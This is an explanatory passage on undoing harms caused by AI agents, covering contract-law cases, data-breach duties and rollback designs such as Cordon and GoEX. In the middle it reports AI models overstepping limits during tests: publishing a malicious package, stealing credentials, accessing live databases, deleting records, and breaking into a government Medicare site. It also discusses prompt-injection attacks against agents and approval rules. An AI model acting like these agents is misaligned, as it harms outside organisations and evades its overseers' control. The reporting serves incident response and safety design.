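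Quoine's chief technology officer saw the trades the next morning. According to the Singapore International Commercial Court's trial judgment, *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), the officer thought the price so abnormal that the trades should be reversed, and Quoine took the bitcoin back from B2C2's account. Quoine's terms stated that a filled order was irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the customers whose positions it had closed would never knowingly have agreed to such a price, so the trades were void for mistake. Four of the five appeal judges rejected this because, in their view, the customers were mistaken about how the platform would behave, not about the terms of the contracts. Even if a mistake about the platform had been enough, Quoine would still have had to show that B2C2 knew of it.

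A program that always follows fixed rules has no knowledge of its own, so the majority asked whether B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, knew or should have known that only a mistaken buyer would accept the preset price, and had set out to exploit this. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* explains that the relevant period ran from the writing of the program until the contract was made. The first court had considered only the time of writing.

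The majority found that Boonen had neither expected this chain of events nor planned to profit from it, so Quoine had broken its contract by reversing the trades. Asia Law Network cites the email Boonen sent when he noticed the trades, with a subject line about a major database breakdown and a request for an urgent call. The court overturned a second finding, that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust, and left the damages for later.

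The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have allowed the reversal. He thought it artificial to ask what a programmer had foreseen months earlier, and would have asked what an honest, reasonable trader would have thought on seeing these trades and their circumstances. In his view, such a trader would have recognised at once that something had gone badly wrong, so a court should not let B2C2 keep the gain.

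The majority's test makes trades predictable, because a trader who hasn't planned to exploit mistakes can rely on a completed trade, however odd it looks later. But the test works poorly for language-model agents. The developer of a purchasing agent doesn't set a fixed price and can't foresee most of the agent's offers, so will rarely have the knowledge the test requires. A customer who accidentally sells a €2,500 machine to such an agent for €25 could find it almost impossible to get out of the contract.

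Mance's test would handle that sale better, because any reasonable buyer would doubt the price. But it would also open more completed deals to dispute. The majority limited its reasoning to programs that follow fixed rules, so a court could still choose a different test for AI agents.

Quoine could have protected itself with a clause that allowed it to cancel trades far from the market price, as stock exchanges do. Without one, it should have asked B2C2 to agree or gone to court before reversing the trades. The same applies to a company whose agent has overpaid a supplier. If the company deducts the money from the next invoice without the right to do so, the supplier can sue for the unpaid amount.

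### Moffatt v Air Canada

An automated statement can be costly even if it doesn't create a contract. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that he could claim the reduction within 90 days of the date the ticket was issued. He bought full-price tickets to attend his grandmother's funeral, but the airline refused his claim because its policy didn't allow requests after travel.

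Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Air Canada suggested the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in February 2024 and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. The correct policy was on another page, but Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the site was more accurate than another.

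The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that Air Canada had carelessly given Moffatt false information on which he reasonably relied. It awarded him C$650.88 for the difference in fares, and interest and fees brought the total to about C$812. Air Canada could correct the chatbot for later customers, but that wouldn't have returned Moffatt's money.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that answered questions, not an agent that could buy or sell. It still suggests that a company will struggle to deny responsibility for what its software tells a customer. There is less law on purchases made by agents. According to Chargeflow's guide, Regulation Z's standard for apparent authority was untested for AI agents in November 2026.

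### Who should bear the loss

The best argument for reversal is that the user of a faulty agent may have done nothing wrong. A consumer can set a clear limit but can't inspect the model or predict when it will ignore that limit. Consumers might also avoid agents if one bad purchase could empty an account.

Finality also protects people who did nothing wrong. A bookseller that received a valid order, packed the books and paid for delivery couldn't see what the customer had told the agent. If customers could cancel whenever they blamed the software, they could keep the purchases that turned out well and reverse the rest. A trader could profit greatly by keeping purchases that rose in price and reporting an agent error for those that fell.

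Making the agent's provider pay would spare both the buyer and the seller. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney argued at a banking conference in November 2026 that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. Providers can improve the software and spread the cost over many users. But they would need a reliable record of the instructions, or users could falsely claim after a bad purchase that they had set a limit. Providers might also refuse vague requests or charge more for them.

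For now, the operator of a faulty agent usually depends on the counterparty's goodwill as well as on its own legal rights. Staff should write to the counterparty as soon as they find the mistake, because a seller who hasn't shipped loses little by cancelling. The message should give the transaction's reference number, explain what the agent was supposed to do and offer to pay reasonable costs. Until the two sides agree, nobody should use or resell the goods, since that could look like accepting the deal.

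## Handling sent messages, disclosed data and published code

A disclosure can't be reversed the way an overpayment can, because people can't return what they have read. Suppose the publisher's faulty agent answers a question from Halden Print and attaches the wrong spreadsheet. The spreadsheet contains the home addresses and bank details of 40 authors, the illnesses that delayed three of their manuscripts, and the password to the publisher's sales system. A manager at Halden opens it, and a colleague saves a copy.

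If Halden deletes only the email, the saved copy remains. Even if it deletes both, the manager still knows about the illnesses, and the publisher can't confirm that there was no third copy. For the same reason, Waghmare and Sufi don't let an operator lower a disclosure from R4, their irreversible class, by keeping a backup.

Several remedies can still limit the harm, and most disclosures need more than one of them.

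| Remedy | What it achieves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Recall or deletion | Fewer people see the information from then on | Whatever people have already read or copied |
| Correction | People who received a false statement learn the truth | Anything they did before the correction arrived |
| Replacement of a leaked secret | The old password or key stops working | Anything someone did with it earlier |
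| Notice to those affected | They can protect themselves | The disclosure itself |

A correction can't help with the spreadsheet, because everything in it is true. But the agent also emailed Halden to say that its invoice had been paid, when the money had gone to someone else's account. Halden may have closed the invoice, so the publisher should send a correction that identifies the wrong statement and gives the right one. A correction should go to everyone who received the original message, and it shouldn't repeat confidential material from it.

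### Passwords and medical records

The publisher can make the leaked password to its sales system useless by changing it, even if copies of the spreadsheet remain. It can't do anything similar about the note on an author's illness, which is harmful because it is true. Bank details can be replaced, but with more effort than a password, since an author who opens a new account has to tell everyone who pays into the old one.

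The publisher should therefore change the password before it asks Halden to delete anything. Changing it takes minutes and doesn't depend on Halden's cooperation. Anyone who used the same password elsewhere needs to change it there too.

Replacing a secret prevents only its future use. If the agent sent the password at 10:00 on Monday and staff changed it at 16:00 on Wednesday, they have 54 hours of the sales system's records to check for unfamiliar logins, downloads and new accounts. An intruder who created another account in that time could still log in after the password was changed.

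If an agent has saved a password in a shared code repository, deleting it from the current file leaves it in the earlier commits and in any copies people have downloaded since. Staff can rewrite the repository's history, but this doesn't change the downloaded copies, so they should treat the password as exposed and replace it before rewriting the history.

Encryption can prevent much of this harm. If the agent had sent an encrypted file without its key, Halden would hold a copy it couldn't read.

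### What recall and deletion do

When someone sends an email to another company, the sender's mail server passes a copy to the recipient's server. SMTP, the standard protocol for this, has no command for taking the copy back. Microsoft Outlook's recall feature therefore works only between mailboxes in the same organisation, where one administrator's system controls both. The newer version of recall can remove messages that a colleague has already opened, but it can't remove a copy that the colleague forwarded to a customer.

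Gmail's "Undo Send" holds a message for 5 to 30 seconds before sending it, and the sender can cancel it during that time. That gives a person enough time to catch a wrong address, but it won't help if someone finds the mistake in a log the next day.

An operator keeps more control when its agent sends a link instead of an attachment. Staff can disable the link, and the storage service's records may show whether anyone opened the file. If nobody did, disabling the link prevents the disclosure. Otherwise, it prevents only further reading through that link.

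Deleting a public post removes it from the platform that published it. Search engines may keep showing an extract until they revisit the page, although the site's owner can ask them to do so sooner. Web archives, screenshots and notification emails are outside the platform's control. On Mastodon, a social network that runs on many independent servers, the author's server sends the others a request to delete their copies, but some may not comply.

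Before deleting a post, staff should save it along with its address and any figures on who saw it, because they may need those details for a correction or a notice.

### Withdrawing a software package

Published code can do damage on computers whose owners have never heard of the agent. Developers often build programs from packages that other people have written, which they download from a public registry. PyPI is the main registry for the Python programming language. Its package owners can withdraw a release in two ways:

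- **Yanking** marks the release as withdrawn. Installation programs normally skip it, but they still install it for someone who requests that exact version.
- **Deletion** removes the files from PyPI, so nobody can download them from there.

Yanking is often better than deletion for a release that is merely faulty, because deletion can break projects that depend on that exact version. A malicious release should be deleted. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript, owners can generally remove a package themselves within 72 hours of publishing it if no other public package depends on it. After that, they must meet stricter conditions.

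Neither method removes the package from a computer that has already installed it. Companies may also keep copies in private mirrors of the registry, or in the system images they use to set up new machines. The package can therefore keep spreading inside a company after it has disappeared from the public registry.

Public download figures don't identify the people who installed a package, so its publisher usually can't write to them individually. A public warning should name the affected versions and explain how to check for them. If malicious code has already run, the machine's owner has to uninstall it, find out what it changed, and replace any passwords or keys it could have read.

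### The package that ran on 15 systems

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a malicious package that one of the company's models, Claude Mythos 5, published on PyPI during a security test that was supposed to have no internet access. PyPI's own security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 systems had downloaded and run it.

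One of the 15 belonged to a security company that installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent the company's credentials to the model, which used them to reach more of the company's systems. Removing the package from PyPI couldn't undo that, so someone had to replace the credentials and examine the systems the model had reached.

In a longer assessment published in September, Anthropic concluded that all 15 systems probably belonged to security vendors that were deliberately testing new packages in isolation, which is less alarming than 15 infected office computers would be. But Anthropic also reported that the model had used the stolen credentials to get into a vendor's live database, so quick withdrawal and cautious recipients did not prevent a serious breach.

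The package was part of one of three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July. Anthropic began reviewing test records on 23 July, stopped all cybersecurity tests that day and found the incidents the next day. On 27 July it notified the three organisations affected. The two it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything, and Anthropic began helping them with repairs. It also gave PyPI's team technical details for identifying the package.

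In another of the incidents, an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, took credentials from a company and accessed a database with several hundred rows of live data. According to the September assessment, it also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The company can replace the credentials and, if it has a backup, restore the deleted records. It can also seek deletion of the downloaded copies and tell the users that their data was taken.

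Anthropic needed more than one search to find out whom to notify. Its July review covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set of records of runs that also had internet access. In August it found a fourth incident in those records. The incident dated from January, so the people affected had gone about seven months without a warning. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, used an automatic filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other incidents of similar severity.

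### The Medicare portal

Australia's government did not learn until nearly three months later that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its websites. The agent had been researching medical spending, and the site published statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent broke in on 18 June 2026, or early on 19 June in eastern Australia. The table uses Australian dates from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on documents released to parliament.

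| Period | What was happening | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | OpenAI had not yet recorded the breach | At most 54 days |
| 12 August to 10 September | OpenAI knew but had not told the government | At least 29 days |
| 10 to 15 September | The agency received the warning, checked it and took the site offline | 5 days |

OpenAI sent its notice to an address where the public can report security problems at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Nobody there saw it for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. A sender who wants a fast response should contact a named person and keep trying until someone confirms receipt.

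According to the notice, the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data or kept a way back in. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* adds that the information the agent accessed included aggregate health statistics.

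Much of this could be fixed. Services Australia took the site offline, started correcting its code, and checked its own logs for any agent actions missing from the notice. The minister responsible asked for the data to move to the government's newer, better-protected platform. The test file could be deleted. The information the agent had read could not be made secret again, although aggregate statistics do little harm. The file names and settings could help a future intruder, which is a good reason to change the system they describe.

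At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised. He said the company had wanted more facts before contacting anyone, and had since learned that it was better to warn people with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email. The company confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian government sites. By then, it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

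Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI would now notify affected organisations immediately. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he cited a later breach in New South Wales, where the company alerted the state government within 48 hours. The response improved partly because OpenAI had begun to monitor its models in real time during tests, which helped it detect breaches.

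A separate government review led to 18 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them on 10 November. They include compulsory reporting of AI incidents, which is planned for legislation in 2027, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. At the October hearings, OpenAI and Anthropic had acknowledged that they still decided for themselves whether to report. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law, and that police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. No court has therefore examined that view of the law.

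### Deadlines under the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already sets a compulsory deadline for reporting personal data breaches. It defines such a breach as a security failure that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. An agent that deletes a customer database can therefore cause a breach even if no outsider sees the records. Aggregate statistics that identify nobody fall outside the rules, so a case like the Medicare portal might not trigger them.

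The main duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. They depend on how much risk the breach creates for the people concerned:

| Risk to people | Whom the controller must tell | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | Nobody, but it must keep an internal record of the breach | None for notification |
| A risk | The data protection authority | Without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware |
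| A high risk | The authority and the people affected | The same for the authority; without undue delay for the people |

A controller that misses the 72-hour deadline has to explain why. It can report before it has all the facts, because Article 33 of the GDPR lets it supply information in stages. This provision addresses the problem that OpenAI cited in Australia.

The controller needn't tell the people affected if encryption made the data unreadable to whoever received it, or if later measures mean the high risk is no longer likely to materialise. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, it must instead make a public announcement or do something equally effective.

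The deadline for reporting a breach runs from when the controller becomes aware of it, however long ago it happened. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, interprets awareness as a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. It allows the controller a short investigation before treating it as aware.

Suppose the agent sent the spreadsheet to Halden on 1 June. At 9:00 on Monday 22 June an employee finds the email in the log, and by 15:00 has opened the attachment and confirmed what it contains. The publisher is aware by then at the latest, so it should report within 72 hours, by 15:00 on Thursday 25 June. The three weeks before anyone noticed the email don't count. The illnesses and bank details probably create a high risk, so the publisher should also tell the authors promptly. If it trusts Halden and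 Halden confirms in writing that it has deleted every copy, the risk may be lower, but the publisher should still record the breach internally.

If the deadline for reporting a breach starts only when an organisation becomes aware of it, the organisation has little reason to look for breaches. Other parts of the GDPR partly make up for this by requiring suitable security measures, and the European Data Protection Board expects organisations to investigate warnings promptly. A company that leaves an alert unread can't safely assume that the deadline isn't running.

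In the Medicare case, a 72-hour deadline would have required notice by 15 August if OpenAI's internal record of 12 August had counted as awareness. That was 26 days before the email arrived, but still 57 days after the access. Only earlier detection could have shortened that remaining delay.

Many companies use agents that another firm runs for them. If that firm handles personal data only on the company's instructions, it is a processor under the GDPR and the company is the controller. The processor must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay. The European Data Protection Board generally treats the controller as aware of the breach once the processor has told it. A contract can set a fixed deadline for that notice, such as 24 hours, and name who should receive it.

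In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to the authority only for high-risk breaches, so staff should check the current rule before relying on either figure.

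## Making actions reversible before the agent takes them

Most of the repairs described so far depended on something that existed before the fault, such as a saved copy, a cancellation period or a credential the agent didn't hold. PocketOS got its data back because its hosting provider happened to keep copies that customers couldn't see. An operator who arranges such things in advance relies less on luck, though every precaution has some drawback.

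| Precaution | What it allows after a fault | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Saved prior state | Exact restoration of an edited file or record | Storage, and a short delay before each change |
| Soft deletion, which hides a record and erases it later | Recovery of anything deleted by mistake | Storage, and private data kept for longer |
| Backups that the agent cannot reach | Recovery even if the agent deletes everything it can | A separate account, more storage and practice in restoring |
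| Delayed sending | Cancellation before a message leaves | Every message arrives late |
| Escrow, in which a third party holds a payment until both sides meet agreed conditions | Return of the money before its release | A fee, and a seller who waits to be paid |
| Spending limits | No reversal, but a cap on the loss | Legitimate large purchases stop too |
| Approval for irreversible steps | Refusal before the action | Staff time and attention |

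### What the precautions require

A saved copy is useful only if it exists before the change, so Waghmare and Sufi don't count an agent's edit as restorable until the copy has been confirmed. They also require the operator to state how to restore the copy and how long to keep it.

Soft deletion protects records only if the agent can't also have them permanently erased. Soft deletion can conflict with privacy law when a customer has asked a company to delete their data, so staff need a separate way to erase those records permanently.

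Database engineers set two targets for backups. The recovery-point objective is how much recent work the company can tolerate losing, and the recovery-time objective is how long it can wait for a working system. A shop that takes 600 orders a day, spread evenly, and backs up every night can lose up to 600 of them. Hourly backups would reduce that to 25 but take up more storage. Ding and colleagues found that researchers working on agents' memory haven't adopted these targets, and that they study rollback mechanisms but almost never measure how well they work.

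Delaying a message gives staff time to cancel it. In the earlier example, 15 of the agent's 50 effects an hour were messages and other effects that nobody could take back. Suppose the company holds each of these for two hours. If staff notice the fault within two hours, they can cancel them all, but if they take 24 hours, they can cancel only the last 30 of 360. The delay also makes every customer with an urgent question wait two hours for an answer. It is therefore most useful when something checks the messages while they are held.

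Escrow suits larger purchases. If the publisher's agent orders €4,000 of printing for the wrong title, staff can catch the mistake before the money is released, though the publisher may still owe the printer for work already done. Chan and colleagues list escrow among the ways to enforce commitments between agents, but they warn that an agent that misunderstands its user could commit money to something the user doesn't want. They also point out that software can enforce an agreement automatically only if it has a reliable digital source for the facts. Such a source is easier to find for a download than for a pallet of books.

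A spending limit needs to cover the total as well as each payment. If the only limit is €500 per payment, a faulty agent can spend €50,000 in 100 payments. The bank or card issuer should enforce the limit, because a faulty model may ignore one that appears only in its instructions.

Approving an agent's actions takes people's attention. Chan and colleagues note that people may ignore warnings that are too frequent or hard to understand, and may trust an automated system without checking it. Refusing irreversible actions outright avoids this problem but blocks useful work, as POLAR's results on retail tasks suggested. POLAR can also prompt the user to confirm an action, but Kang and colleagues withheld their comparison of prompting with refusing because their archived results conflicted with their submitted table.

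### GoEX and checking afterwards

An early proposal was to let the agent act and have a person check the result. In *GOEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that people can often judge an outcome more easily than the code that would produce it, much as they would taste a cake rather than check its recipe. They accept that checking the process may be better for an audit report.

Checking afterwards is safe only if someone can undo a bad result or the result can't do much damage. GoEX, their program for running agents' actions, offers two kinds of undo:

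- **Reversal:** the action takes effect immediately, and a language model writes a second command to reverse it. Other people can keep working, but the second command may be wrong.
- **Versioning:** for a database, GoEX leaves the transaction open until the user accepts or rejects the change. For files, it saves earlier versions in Git. This is more reliable, but other users may have to wait for the open transaction, and the saved versions take up space.

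For actions on online services, GoEX looks up the reversing command in a table. If the table has none, the model writes one, and GoEX records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues aim for the model to be wrong at most once. Developers who can't accept even one failure can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to those commands.

GoEX can also test a change to a file or database, along with its reversal, in an isolated environment. Copying a whole database would use a lot of resources, so the model generates a small substitute for it. The model therefore writes the action, the undo command and the test, and one misunderstanding could make all three wrong.

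When an action can't be undone, GoEX limits the possible damage by giving the agent credentials only for the service the user's request needs. A request to send a message on Slack, a workplace chat service, wouldn't give the agent access to the user's bank. GoEX identifies the service by searching for matching words in the request. This is crude, since a request to tell a colleague on Slack about a bank statement might give the agent access to both.

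Patil and colleagues describe a design but report no measurements of how well it works. They also count deleting a Slack message as undoing it, even though people may already have read it. Their suggestion that services offer a dry run, or a preview of what a command would do, is more promising for messages because the user can reject a message before anyone receives it.

### One task through Cordon

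Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe a program that applies this kind of check to a whole task. It relies on staged effects, which are actions that software prepares and holds back until a check releases them. Their example is an agent that has to find out why a service failed and tell the engineers on call:

1. The agent reads the service's logs, which happen to contain an API key, a kind of password for programs. Cordon records the logs as a source that contains a secret.
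2. The agent runs commands to summarise the failures, and Cordon records that the summary came from the logs.
3. The agent writes a note on how to fix the fault. Cordon saves it in a private version of the workspace, where the agent can read it but nobody else can see it yet.
4. The agent writes a Slack message based on the summary. Cordon puts it in an outbox, together with its destination and a record of where its contents came from.
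5. Cordon checks the four steps together. It finds a path from the secret to the Slack channel and checks whether that channel may receive such material.
6. If the check passes, Cordon moves the note into the real workspace and sends the message. If it fails, Cordon discards the note and cancels the message. It can also hold the message for a person's approval, which applies only to that action and destination for a limited time.

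Each of the agent's steps looks reasonable on its own. A filter that searches outgoing messages for the key could miss an encoded version, but Cordon tracks where the text came from. The disadvantage is that someone has to spend time approving a summary of a log that contains a key, even if the summary itself is harmless.

### How Cordon performed

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows built to end in a forbidden action, such as leaking a secret or deleting a large number of files. Without protection, all 45 actions took effect. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14, detected five only afterwards and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. This is limited evidence of Cordon's effectiveness, because the rules it enforces also defined what counted as a violation. The results for the other checks may not show how the original products would perform, since the checks were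 adaptations.

Cordon's checks didn't noticeably hinder the agent on ordinary tasks. On part of τ-bench, the agent scored 90 per cent with Cordon and 87.5 per cent without it. On part of Terminal-Bench, it scored 100 per cent in both cases.

In the 45 risky workflows, the average task took 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds with Cordon when every approval request was granted. When all requests were rejected, the average fell to 23.6 seconds because rejected tasks ended early. Approvals came quickly in these tests, but a manager in a meeting could delay the same task by an hour.

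The tests of undo are more directly relevant to clean-up. Chen and colleagues ran 15 trials in which an agent made a mistake in its files, the software undid it, and a check then tested whether work could continue.

| Method | Typical time to undo | Differences left behind (median) | Follow-up checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4 milliseconds | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 11 milliseconds | 73 | 0 of 15 |
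| Git reset | 12 milliseconds | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset, then removal of untracked files | 22 milliseconds | 0 | 12 of 15 |

The Git restore and reset commands left behind files that Git wasn't tracking. Removing those files solved most of the problem, but it didn't restore changed file permissions. Cordon undoes changes quickly because it only has to discard its private version of the workspace. But it has to copy the workspace before running a command, so commands take longer to start in a large workspace.

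Cordon's guarantees cover only actions that pass through it and whose effects it can observe. If a plug-in can't describe its effects, Cordon either rejects the call or records that the action went beyond its control.

### When the next step needs a reply

Staging works for the Slack message because the agent doesn't need an answer to finish its task. Suppose instead that the publisher's agent has to ask Halden Print for a price and then order as many copies as €3,000 will buy. If the software holds the first email until it has checked the whole task, Halden never receives the question, so the agent never learns the price and can't produce a complete task to check. The agent could guess the price, but then the software would be checking an order based on a guess.

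One solution is to split the task at each reply. The software checks and releases the question, waits for the price, and then checks the order separately. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) divides an agent's work similarly, into cycles of exploring, acting and checking, and passes on only the results that survive the check. Its system analyses data in its own workspace, where it can discard a failed cycle, but the publisher can't take back the afternoon that Halden spent preparing a quotation. If the order later fails its check, the publisher has to compensate for the earlier step, as in a saga.

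The outside party can also help by making the first step provisional. A hotel can reserve an amount on a guest's card before collecting it, and some airlines hold a seat for a day before payment. The agent then learns the real price and can still cancel for free. But the airline can't sell the seat to anyone else during the hold, so it may charge for it or refuse.

### Undoing failed repairs in STRATUS

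An agent that repairs a live computer system also needs to see how the system responds, because it often has to make a change to find out whether the change works. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a group of agents that repair cloud services. If a repair makes the problem worse, an undo agent reverses it.

According to Kang and colleagues' summary, STRATUS saves a checkpoint for each limited set of actions and measures the severity of the fault with a single number. The undo agent keeps a stack of the actions, with the latest on top. Suppose severity is the number of active alerts, and a service has three. An agent moves traffic to another server and then lowers a memory limit, and the number of alerts rises to seven. The undo agent restores the memory limit and then moves the traffic back. The agents can then try another repair without dealing with the damage from the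 failed one.

*STRATUS* reports a success rate for repairs at least 1.5 times that of the best earlier agents on two sets of test problems, AIOpsLab and ITBench. The advantage held across several models. The comparison is between complete systems, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the undo agent.

The method depends on measuring damage quickly and reliably. A cloud service has alerts, but there is no comparable measure of how much a badly worded letter has harmed an author's trust. Reversing the repair also doesn't recover a sale the shop lost while the service was down. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of cloud computing research, found that evidence for practices such as rollback in agent applications came mainly from code repositories and test environments. It found only one study of such applications in actual use.

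### How often a person would have to approve

If software can neither stage an action nor undo it, a person can still approve or refuse it. Waghmare and Sufi estimated how many approval requests this would produce by replaying 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two benchmarks. For each action, they checked whether a given rule would have paused the agent to ask for approval.

The agent was not under attack in 1,209 of the runs, and the other 949 contained planted instructions meant to turn it against its user. By the benchmark's own test, 47 of these attacks succeeded, and Waghmare and Sufi could link 29 of those to a particular action.

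The researchers compared several rules for when an agent needs approval. A read/write rule requires approval before any action that changes something, while a high-severity rule requires it only before the most serious actions. Their session guard uses the reversibility classes and, once the agent has read data, also requires approval before any action that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list.

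| Rule | Attack actions covered, of 29 | Requests in 1,209 benign runs | Successful benign runs with no request, of 770 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-severity rule | 9 | 1,087 | 312 |
| Read/write rule | 18 | 1,895 | 118 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 | 119 |
| Session guard that treats web visits as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 | 119 |
| Session guard with saved copies of private files | 29 | 1,903 | 120 |

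The session guard covered 11 more attack actions than the read/write rule and made only nine more requests in benign runs. All 11 depend on how the guard treats web pages. To open a page, an agent sends the page's address to a website, and an attacker can trick the agent into putting stolen data in that address, so the guard treats opening a page as a possible data leak. When Waghmare and Sufi treated it as ordinary reading, coverage fell back to 18 attack actions. A company whose agents never open web pages shouldn't expect the same gain.

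The replay didn't measure how much harm the rules would have prevented. Nobody answered the approval requests, and the recorded runs continued past every point where a rule would have paused them. A real approver might have let an attack through or refused a legitimate payment.

The replay is more informative about the burden on staff. At an assumed 30 seconds each, 1,904 requests would take someone almost 16 hours. The session guard would have interrupted 651 of the 770 successful benign runs at least once. The high-severity rule would have interrupted far fewer, but it missed 20 of the 29 attack actions.

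Saving copies of private files barely reduced the number of requests. Of 59 recorded additions to files, only 15 met the conditions for exact restoration, and one of those was in a benign run. An operator whose agents mostly edit private files might avoid many more requests, so counting an agent's actions before choosing a rule is worthwhile.

### Shared rollback infrastructure

A single operator can set up most of the precautions above. Chan and colleagues propose rollback infrastructure that would work across many agents and businesses. It would give people a standard way to request a reversal and the means to carry it out. Few services outside banking and social media offer anything similar, and demand could grow quickly if attackers often hijack agents.

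Such a system could also make some new deals possible. Two people could let their agents trade on condition that an independent party reverses the deal if it finds that one agent manipulated the other. The operator of a messaging channel could withdraw a message designed to spread from agent to agent, which would protect the agents that hadn't yet read it.

Merchants have a good reason to resist reversible orders, because they can't predict how many will be reversed. Suppose a bookseller sells 1,000 copies of a book a month to customers' agents. If customers reverse 2 per cent of the orders in March and 15 per cent in April, the bookseller gets back 20 copies and then 150, and can't tell how many to reorder. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty, as well as the cost of reviewing requests for reversal. They suggest that governments could step in if the benefits are greater than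 the costs, as the United States did with its law on disputed card payments.

Easy reversal could also make people less careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. Developers might put less work into oversight and users might stop watching their agents, since whoever runs the reversal system would bear the cost of their mistakes. Chan and colleagues reply that reversal could be available only to users who pay for insurance, through a premium, a deductible (a fixed amount of each loss that the user pays first) or a co-payment (a share of the rest).

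An invented example shows how far this reply works. Suppose an agent's mistake costs €1,000, the deductible is €100 and the co-payment is 20 per cent. The user pays €100 + 0.20 × €900 = €280, and the insurer pays the other €720. If the user checks the agent's orders every month, the chance of such a mistake falls from 5 to 1 per cent. The average monthly saving from these checks depends on who bears the loss:

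- **No reversal:** the user saves 0.04 × €1,000 = €40.
- **Free reversal:** the user saves nothing.
- **Reversal under the policy:** the user saves 0.04 × €280 = €11.20.

If the checks take €20 of staff time a month, they are worth doing, because they prevent €40 of losses. But a user with this policy saves money by skipping them. A higher deductible would give users more reason to be careful, but it would make the insurance less useful to someone who had done nothing wrong. An insurer could instead require the checks or charge less to users who make them.

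The reply is weaker for developers, who have the most influence over an agent's reliability but pay none of the user's deductible. They would have more reason to improve their agents if premiums depended on each agent's record, because users would prefer agents that cost less to insure. Chan and colleagues raise the related open question of whether access to reversal could depend on an agent's reliability. Both approaches need data on how often agents fail and how often reversals work. Ding and colleagues found no agreed definition of when an agent that keeps records between sessions has recovered, so insurers would have trouble comparing products.

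Insurance that refunds only the customer also leaves the bookseller with 150 returned copies and the shipping bill. A fixed payment to the bookseller for each reversal would cover part of that cost, and a short deadline for requesting reversals would show sooner which sales are final.
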